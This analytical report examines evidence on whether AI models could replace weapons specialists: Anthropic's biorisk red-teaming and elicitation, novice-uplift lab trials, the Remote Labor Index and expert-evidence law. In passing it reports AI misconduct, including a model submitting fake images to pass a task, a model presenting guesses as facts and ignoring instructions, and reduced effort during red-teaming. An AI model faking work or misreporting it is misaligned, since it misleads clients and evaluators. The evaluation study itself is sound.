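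In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, a defensive task that calls for some of the same skills. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

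This exercise comes closest to testing whether the model can replace specialists, but every team had the model. The threshold requires comparing generalists who have the model with specialists who have only 2023 AI. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that specialists working without it would have done worse. If so, the generalists were closer to replacing specialists than their scores imply. But there were only five teams, they wrote plans without carrying them out, and a biologist with a PhD is not necessarily one of the world's few hundred best.

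### The automated tasks and the reasons for the answer

Anthropic also worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics to test the model on two automated tasks. In one, the model received measurements of some RNA sequences but wasn't told what they measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

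Across eight attempts, the model's average design score beat at least three-quarters of the people, and its average prediction score beat at least nine in ten. One attempt scored higher on prediction than the best person. In the other task, the model had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge, it outperformed a standard specialised program. Nobody had measured how well people do on that task.

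Anthropic treats these results as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, since a short task with a clear score covers only a small part of developing a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted how often developers used an even narrower kind of test, questions with fixed answers that a computer can grade. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

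The decision therefore depended mainly on what people saw when they worked with the model. Anthropic identified four weaknesses that each counted against substitution:

- It recombined published knowledge well but rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it kept returning to the same design.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, made optimistic plans and missed how errors accumulate over a long project.
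- It almost never invented citations, but sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found.
- It gave guesses as firm estimates and wrote plans that ignored practical limits, such as the available staff.

The last two matter a lot for a team with no specialist. Reviewers found figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. A specialist might notice such a mistake in a minute, but a team without one might base months of work on it. If a model makes mistakes that only an expert can catch, the team still needs an expert, however good the model's other advice is.

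The lack of new ideas is weaker evidence. It shows that the model is not a genius, but a team may not need a genius if competent use of published work is enough. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Mythos 5's strategic judgment. A team may be stuck because it lacks one specific piece of knowledge, which a model with poor judgment could still supply.

### Whether the tests showed the model's full ability

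Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more time. If they do too little of this, a capable model looks weak. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts.

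On the RNA task, people had up to two or three hours. The model had one million tokens, a powerful processor and two hours to run its tools. At the standard prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million tokens from the later model cost at most $40, less than most specialists would charge for an hour. A weapons programme with millions of dollars could spend thousands of times as much. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, called for elicitation to match a likely adversary's effort.

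There is some evidence that Mythos 5.1 could have done better. In a second version of the task, it received a budget of two million tokens and 24 hours, along with reports of eight earlier attempts by another model, and it improved on every measure. The reports may have helped more than the extra budget, but the test can't separate the two effects. Evaluators could separate them by raising the budget in steps without the reports and checking where the scores stop rising.

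In the red-teaming, the version without safeguards occasionally refused harmful requests or made less effort, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. This modestly lowered Anthropic's confidence in its conclusion, but it kept the conclusion because it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model. Anthropic also says that better prompts and tools reduced some of the failures, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

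The conclusion that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold is plausible but rests on limited evidence. A small token budget would not easily explain the serious mistakes that experts reported. But if the next model makes fewer of them, a handful of reviewers may not be able to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Who checks the decision

External experts took part in the red-teaming, and Dyno graded the model's work on the RNA task, but Anthropic has not published any outside organisation's judgment on whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the novel-weapons threshold. It did publish an outside assessment of the same model's ability to do AI research, so it could presumably have arranged one for weapons, with suitable secrecy.

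Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model could replace a weapons specialist without triggering that requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it did not request one for the report Anthropic published in August.

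Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The company offers the public the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. These restrictions do not show whether the new model meets the threshold, because Anthropic placed similar restrictions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 after deciding that neither met it.

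### The August 2026 risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the combined risk from its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August covers the period to 15 July. Mowshowitz reproduces its rough estimates for new weapons:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor tries to develop one
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

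Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each threat actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which is ten times higher at both ends and would fit about ten such actors. The top of that range is only 0.2% a year, but the expected loss is large because the event would be worse than COVID-19.

Mowshowitz considers several of the estimates too low, especially the chance of accidental release. The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends on how much the model contributes, so it can't stay fixed as models improve. If a model raised that chance from 5% to 20%, the total would quadruple even if the model still couldn't replace a specialist. This is another reason to keep measuring uplift after changing the threshold to substitution.

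The August report also disclosed a serious safeguard failure. According to The Next Web, for 11 months about 50,000 contractors who rated or tested Anthropic's models could use them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later searched these exchanges with another model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

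That search is reassuring about what the contractors did, but it provides little evidence of what the models could have done for a capable team, since most of the conversations were short and perhaps nobody in the group wanted a weapon. Anthropic accepted that its previous report, from February, had overlooked this route, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

### Replacing Anthropic's own researchers

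The same policy contains a second substitution test. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. If the staff cost $200 million a year, a model that could do all their work for up to $1 billion a year would qualify.

A cost limit makes sense for a company that could employ either people or models. The novel-weapons threshold has no cost limit and doesn't need one, because the team it describes may be unable to hire the specialist at any price. The research test is also easier to check, because Anthropic employs the people whose work is being tested and can watch its models attempt that work every day, whereas it has no weapons programme to observe.

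The other way to cross the research threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of three each year from more computing and another factor of three from better methods, or a factor of nine in total. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It excludes steady progress because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The baseline is therefore the earlier pace of progress, whereas the novel-weapons threshold compares the present with a world that has only older models. AI could do a growing share of research while other sources of progress ran out, and the pace would look normal throughout. The staff replacement test might detect this, but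 only once the models could do everything.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Its main evidence was daily use, in which the model presented guesses as facts, failed to verify important claims and ignored instructions. Anthropic also used a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the cause of a problem using the company's code, logs and messages from before engineers solved it. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its staff to score at least 85%.

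In the August report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on CoBench and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 on a slightly larger set of problems. These scores are good evidence that the models cannot yet replace the staff, but even a score of 90% would not show that a model could, because CoBench does not test whether a model can choose which problems to work on. CoBench also excludes problems that an earlier model could reliably solve, so Model 2's score understates the share of everyday problems it could diagnose.

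METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 over ten working days before its release. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its own progress. It fell below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed researchers up. The biology experts had found a very similar weakness, which was that the model showed poor judgment when it had no clear score to guide it.

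### METR's review of the February report

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's evidence earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had that evidence.

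The survey was too small and its answer options were too coarse. If one researcher in ten believed a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time, so a unanimous no from so few people would be weak evidence. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic later asked staff about another model, Mythos Preview, and they reported an average productivity gain of about four times, which METR suspects was too high.

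METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which accounts for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, lists no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because it thought Anthropic had paid too little attention to the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. The criticism of the new wording for novel weapons is similar, since in both cases a model can do a lot of harm as an aid without replacing anyone.

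METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of reports is more persuasive for research than it would be for weapons, because companies have good reasons to announce that a model can do their researchers' work, while a team that had used one to replace a weapons specialist would keep quiet.

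## Biology trials: measuring what a model adds to a person's ability

Every team in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise had the model, so there was no comparison group to show what the model had added. Two studies from February 2026 included a group without a model. Both tested novices on biology tasks, using models from around mid-2025. The models made no clear difference to how many novices succeeded in a real laboratory, but they more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer tasks.

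### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help beginners with the practical skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

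Active Site recruited 153 people through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

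The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. At first the best models were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

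Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who graded their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main endpoint, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three of the middle tasks:

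| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three middle tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The first row represents four people in one group and five in the other. The interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The last row is more encouraging, but it leaves out the 25 people who missed too many sessions. It is also one of several comparisons, so a single low p-value is weak evidence.

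The researchers had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a beginner has a 40% chance of passing each of three tasks, the chance of passing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If a model raises each chance to 50%, the chance of passing all three almost doubles, to 12.5%. In groups of 77, about five people would succeed without the model and about ten with it, a difference this trial would probably have missed.

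Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but it is still the most useful summary of the trial. AI seems likely to help modestly and unlikely to help a great deal, at least with those models and those users. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell task about six days sooner.

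### Why participants preferred videos

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners learn some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy, better from a demonstration than from text. This is plausible, but participants could choose among three companies' models, and the ratings do not show that YouTube was more helpful than all of them together.

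On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the right ones. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

Some participants may not have used the models well. Two in five never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell task, so more use alone would probably not have improved the results.

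### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems they could solve at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to one condition or the other, typically for one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

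Novices answered about 5% of the problems correctly without models and just over 17% with them, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. That is a large improvement, although the assisted novices still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and a September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats that description, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. A 5% chance of success means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or a probability of about 18%.

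The study also compared model-assisted novices against experts who had only the internet, which is close to a test of substitution. On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, the assisted novices scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and the unassisted novices 5.1%. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored higher with more time.

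On one long virology task, the models did not help novices, who scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference that is not statistically clear. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on, and they suspect the models added less because nobody had to find the right source. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information, and it would be smaller if the models were compared with people who already know where to look.

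### Why the results differ

Both studies used novices and models of roughly the same generation, so neither the users' lack of training nor the models' age explains much of the difference. The type of work probably matters more. A person can correctly answer a question about contaminated cells without being able to keep a dish clean. The studies also scored success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas in the laboratory study one failure was enough to miss the main endpoint.

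The participants' skill with AI may have mattered too. Some people in the computer study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. Even so, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Laboratory and computer work were not fully separate, because part of the DNA task was done on a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for this task as having requested the right ones, but many of them had also requested several wrong pieces of DNA. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method.

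That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, and 12 of them (41%) did. On the original count, the success rate was 21% (12 out of 56). The higher figure may overstate the whole group's hands-on skill, since people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis is good evidence that poor advice held people back, as well as poor technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

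This is why the age of the models matters now, though it does not explain the difference between the studies. Developers have since released several more generations, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them. METR (2026) published one co-author's reflections on why trials lag behind new models. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four leading models during it. The co-author proposes a new trial about every six months, with cheaper tests for each model in between.

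Later evidence about laboratory work comes mostly from surveys and benchmarks. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratories up to a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

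The criteria depend on what each laboratory did next, which may not have been the best choice. For weapons, it matters more that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and that one-sentence hints showed they often had knowledge they had failed to apply. A team of competent scientists might be able to supply such hints, though a beginner could not.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising by sight that cells are unhealthy. Some biosecurity experts have found this reassuring, since a model trained on text may be unable to pass on what nobody has written down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and depend partly on muscle memory.

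In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 31 December 2025), Brent and McKelvey reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge can be falsely reassuring. They want to break tacit knowledge into separate abilities and test whether a model can explain each one. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a researcher's commentary on the paper, explains the reasoning, which is that a piece of tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words.

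Brent and McKelvey offer two main kinds of evidence. The first is the case of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no real scientific training who managed some difficult chemistry with help from the internet, solving unexpected problems along the way. The second is a set of conversations in which three 2024 models gave accurate guidance on recreating a known virus.

Breivik's case shows that a determined person can succeed without a mentor. But one success is weak evidence of how many people would fail, and Breivik had no AI model, so his case is better evidence for a high baseline than for uplift. The conversations show what a model can explain, but not what a reader could then do.

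The laboratory trial tested that step, and its results are mixed for both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because beginners usually learn it from a mentor, so the result counts against the strong claim that mentorship is essential. However, hardly anyone completed the three middle tasks, even with AI. This no longer looks like support for Olvera once one allows for the bad advice about DNA.

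The two sides are partly talking about different skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a SecureBio article from October, ranks these skills by difficulty. A beginner can learn manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but they think the simplest routes to causing harm do not require it.

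American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and thousands of students take part in a biological engineering competition. Basic skills are therefore common, but most of those students had teachers. The cell task is better evidence that people can learn without a teacher.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also differ in whether basic skills or judgment matters more. Basic skills matter most for the earlier threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training and known kinds of weapons. A team trying to develop a new kind of weapon would already have people skilled at lab work. It would need someone who could work out why an experiment nobody had tried before failed, and neither February study tested that.

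### What AI developers' tests leave open

In June 2025, before either study appeared, Epoch AI examined how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. Leading models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks, often well above the experts. Epoch AI thought a poor score would be good evidence of low risk, but a high score was ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of real work.

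Most of the other tests were hard to assess because developers published few details. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the warning level was five times that. A score of 125% would be impossible if the maximum was 100%, but Anthropic had not stated the maximum. Epoch AI accepted that secrecy can prevent misuse but doubted that this explained all the omissions, such as the lack of information about how much effort had gone into elicitation.

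It identified two objections that the tests did not fully address: the need for physical skill and the need for a laboratory. The Active Site trial has since partly addressed the first. It could not address the second, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. In these respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. But a real group might be more determined than paid volunteers and could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

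Epoch AI concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they did not rule it out. It therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution. This position is sensible, and the 2026 studies do not overturn it. The laboratory trial lowered the estimate of how much 2025 models help amateurs, but the reanalysis is a reason not to apply that estimate to newer models.

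In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold novice uplift.

### Helping a novice and replacing an expert

A real trial of 573 people showed the same pattern as the invented example of Model A, which helped teams without replacing a specialist. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave a group of management consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science tasks outside their normal skills. These consultants scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, but lower than professional data scientists.

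A model that cannot help a novice may still be able to replace an expert. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49.2% and experts 32.5%, but novices using models scored only 25.3%. Someone who saw only the novices' result would have concluded that the models fell short of the experts, when it was the novices who held the score down.

The difference could be much larger in practical work. Suppose a project needs both a rare specialist's advice and practical skill. Out of 100 skilled teams, 10 succeed without a specialist, 60 with one, and 58 with a model instead. Out of 100 teams of novices, none succeeds without the model and only one succeeds with it, because the others cannot carry out its advice. A trial with novices would show almost no uplift, even though the model could almost replace the specialist for skilled teams.

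Only the trial with skilled teams would address Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, but it would be much harder to run. According to METR's account of the Active Site trial, experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and such research needs closer oversight because it is dangerous.

### Judging finished work in the Remote Labor Index

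Researchers can test directly whether a model can replace a person when the work is safe and its product can be delivered by computer. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects to complete without a human partner. The index contains 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

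Human judges compare each result with a professional's finished version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

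Some of this growth came from how the models were run. In the July round, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend per project, compared with $50 for other models, because it cost more to run. These are reasonable forms of elicitation, since a real client could pay for them too, but they make it hard to compare the models alone.

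The organisers also tried using AI judges, which overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model file. A biology evaluation that relied on written plans could miss the same kind of failure.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% means that a client who gave it ten typical projects could expect about four acceptable results, and would need enough expertise to tell which four. It does not mean that the model can replace 41.3% of freelancers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested those two models and four others on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

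## Expert witnesses and science courts: whether opposing sides find facts more reliably

Most of the evidence about whether a model can replace a weapons expert comes from the company that makes the model, as it did for Mythos 5.1. In a lawsuit, a company with this much at stake would face an opponent who could demand its records and question its witnesses, and a judge or jury would decide who was right. Lawyers have long claimed this is a good way to find facts. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of the claim, with mixed results.

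### What an opponent adds

American trials are adversarial. Lawyers for each party present the evidence and question the witnesses, while the judge and jury are relatively passive, according to the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*. In the inquisitorial systems of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in gathering evidence.

Before a trial, each side can make the other disclose some of its evidence. Another entry, *Discovery*, explains that this is thought to help trials reach the truth because neither side can surprise the other. An opponent who challenged an AI evaluation could ask for every run, including any the developer left out, and for each expert's notes as well as the median score. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no, the sort of error that a reader of a published summary could easily miss.

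Each side can also call its own experts, who have a reason to look for flaws in the other side's evidence and the training to recognise them, and can cross-examine the other side's experts. Suppose an expert reports that a model gave poor advice. Under cross-examination, she admits that she used it for only six hours, without the tools a real team would have, and that a colleague got better answers. She could have put all this in her report, but nobody required her to. Cross-examination can also make an honest expert look unreliable, so the lawyer who called her may question her again. Sometimes this restores the credibility of an expert who deserved to lose it.

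Finally, a judge who decides a case usually gives written reasons, so the losing side can check them for mistakes and appeal, but a jury usually gives none, as in the tattoo case.

### Daubert and Rule 702

Before a jury hears an expert, an American federal judge must decide whether the evidence is reliable enough. The modern standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found no evidence that it did. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because scientists did not generally accept its methods.

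The justices held that general acceptance was only one consideration among several:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

A method can fail on one of these factors and still be good enough. The judge is supposed to examine the method, not the conclusion. The evidence must also fit the question. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a particular night was dark, but not whether the full moon made somebody behave irrationally. The Court sent the case back, and in 1995 the appeals court excluded the families' evidence again.

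Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets conditions that a qualified expert's testimony must meet, and here all of them are required. Under the wording in force since 1 December 2023, the party that calls the expert has to show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony is based on enough facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
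- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Capra (2024), the law professor who assisted the committee behind the amendment, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that many judges had treated thin data or a badly applied method as a question of "weight", so the jury heard the evidence and decided how much to trust it. But sufficient data and a properly applied method were supposed to be conditions for letting the jury hear the evidence at all.

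The last condition is meant to stop experts overstating their results. Capra had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. Lawyers encourage it. In a survey he cites, 84% said an expert's adamant support for their position was important in choosing whom to hire. He drafted an explicit ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it and other committee members feared endless arguments about words like "definitely". The compromise was a small change to the text and an official note, which advises forensic experts whose methods are subjective to avoid claiming complete certainty and tells judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

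It isn't clear how much this has changed. Eighteen months after the amendment took effect, judges, lawyers and commentators still disagreed about whether it had substantially changed the rule, according to the law firm DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*.

### How a small panel's judgment would fare

Suppose a developer went to court to prove that its model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist, and relied on ratings from a small expert panel, like the three chemistry experts who disagreed about Mythos 5.1. The judge would have to assess whether the ratings were reliable even if the panel based them on professional experience rather than science, because the Supreme Court extended that duty to all expert testimony in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999).

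Organisers could test the panel's method by having the experts exchange messages with an unidentified adviser. The adviser would sometimes be the model, sometimes a junior scientist and sometimes a world-leading specialist. If the experts' ratings did not distinguish the specialist from the junior scientist, they would be worthless as evidence about the model. No developer appears to have published such a test of a weapons panel.

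A panel's error rate is unknown until the panel has been tested on cases with known answers. Adding experts may help less than it seems to. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because none of them knows how to get good results from a model, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. It also takes many test cases to establish that a panel is accurate. A panel that judged ten cases correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

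The panel may also be poorly suited to the question. An expert may see little value in advice that she could have given herself but that a team without an expert would find invaluable. Anthropic's scale reduces this problem by requiring a comparison with specialists, but the experts still judged pieces of advice rather than whether a team could finish the whole project.

On the remaining factors, the written scale counts in the panel's favour, and expert red-teaming is common practice among developers. Ordinary peer review is difficult because the details are dangerous to publish. A judge might reasonably let the experts testify that nobody saw world-leading advice in these sessions, but not that the model cannot replace a specialist.

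A judge who excludes weak evidence can still decide the case, because whoever has the burden of proof then loses. A company deciding whether to release a model can't ignore the best evidence it has, so the *Daubert* factors are more useful to it for judging how much to trust that evidence than for deciding whether to exclude it.

Courts have the same difficulty with their own AI tools. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined New York's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. They call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist, and substitute training, checklists and human review. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, points out that a reviewer can check whether a citation is invented by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Similarly, an expert panel can find errors in a model's plan, but can't easily tell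 whether the model could have produced a better one if asked.

### What the experiments found

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether opposing lawyers find more facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a bar fight and pleaded self-defence. The students could buy facts from the experimenters in five rounds, and each fact cost more than the one before. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

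Half of the students represented one of the two men and expected more money if he won. The others had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

Partisans did not generally investigate harder than neutral students. They bought significantly more facts only when 25% of what they found was favourable. In that situation, partisans who faced another partisan bought 27.5 facts on average, and neutral students who faced another neutral student bought 19. Pairs of opposing partisans did not give the judge more facts in total than other pairs, but they did change the balance of those facts:

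| Balance of the facts discovered | Two neutral lawyers presented | One partisan and one neutral | Two opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | 60–40 for the partisan's client | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | About 25–75 | 33–67, with the partisan on the weaker side | 36–64 |

The purchases largely explain the last figure. A partisan with a weak case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, while an opponent with a strong case bought only 17, about 13 of them favourable. Each side presented almost nothing that hurt its own client, so the judge would have received about 7 facts for the weaker case and 13 for the stronger, a split of 35% to 65%.

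Lind and colleagues saw the weaker side's extra effort as protection against an unlucky first sample of the evidence. If the facts were evenly balanced overall but the lawyers first found a lopsided sample, that effort would make the evidence presented more accurate. But if the facts really were lopsided, the same effort would make a weak case look stronger than it really was. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because it measured which evidence reached the judge, not whether the judge decided correctly.

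The column with one partisan is the most relevant to AI companies, because a developer that wants to release its model and faces a neutral reviewer but no opponent is in roughly that position. In the experiment, this arrangement biased the evidence in favour of the partisan every time, even though the neutral lawyer was honest.

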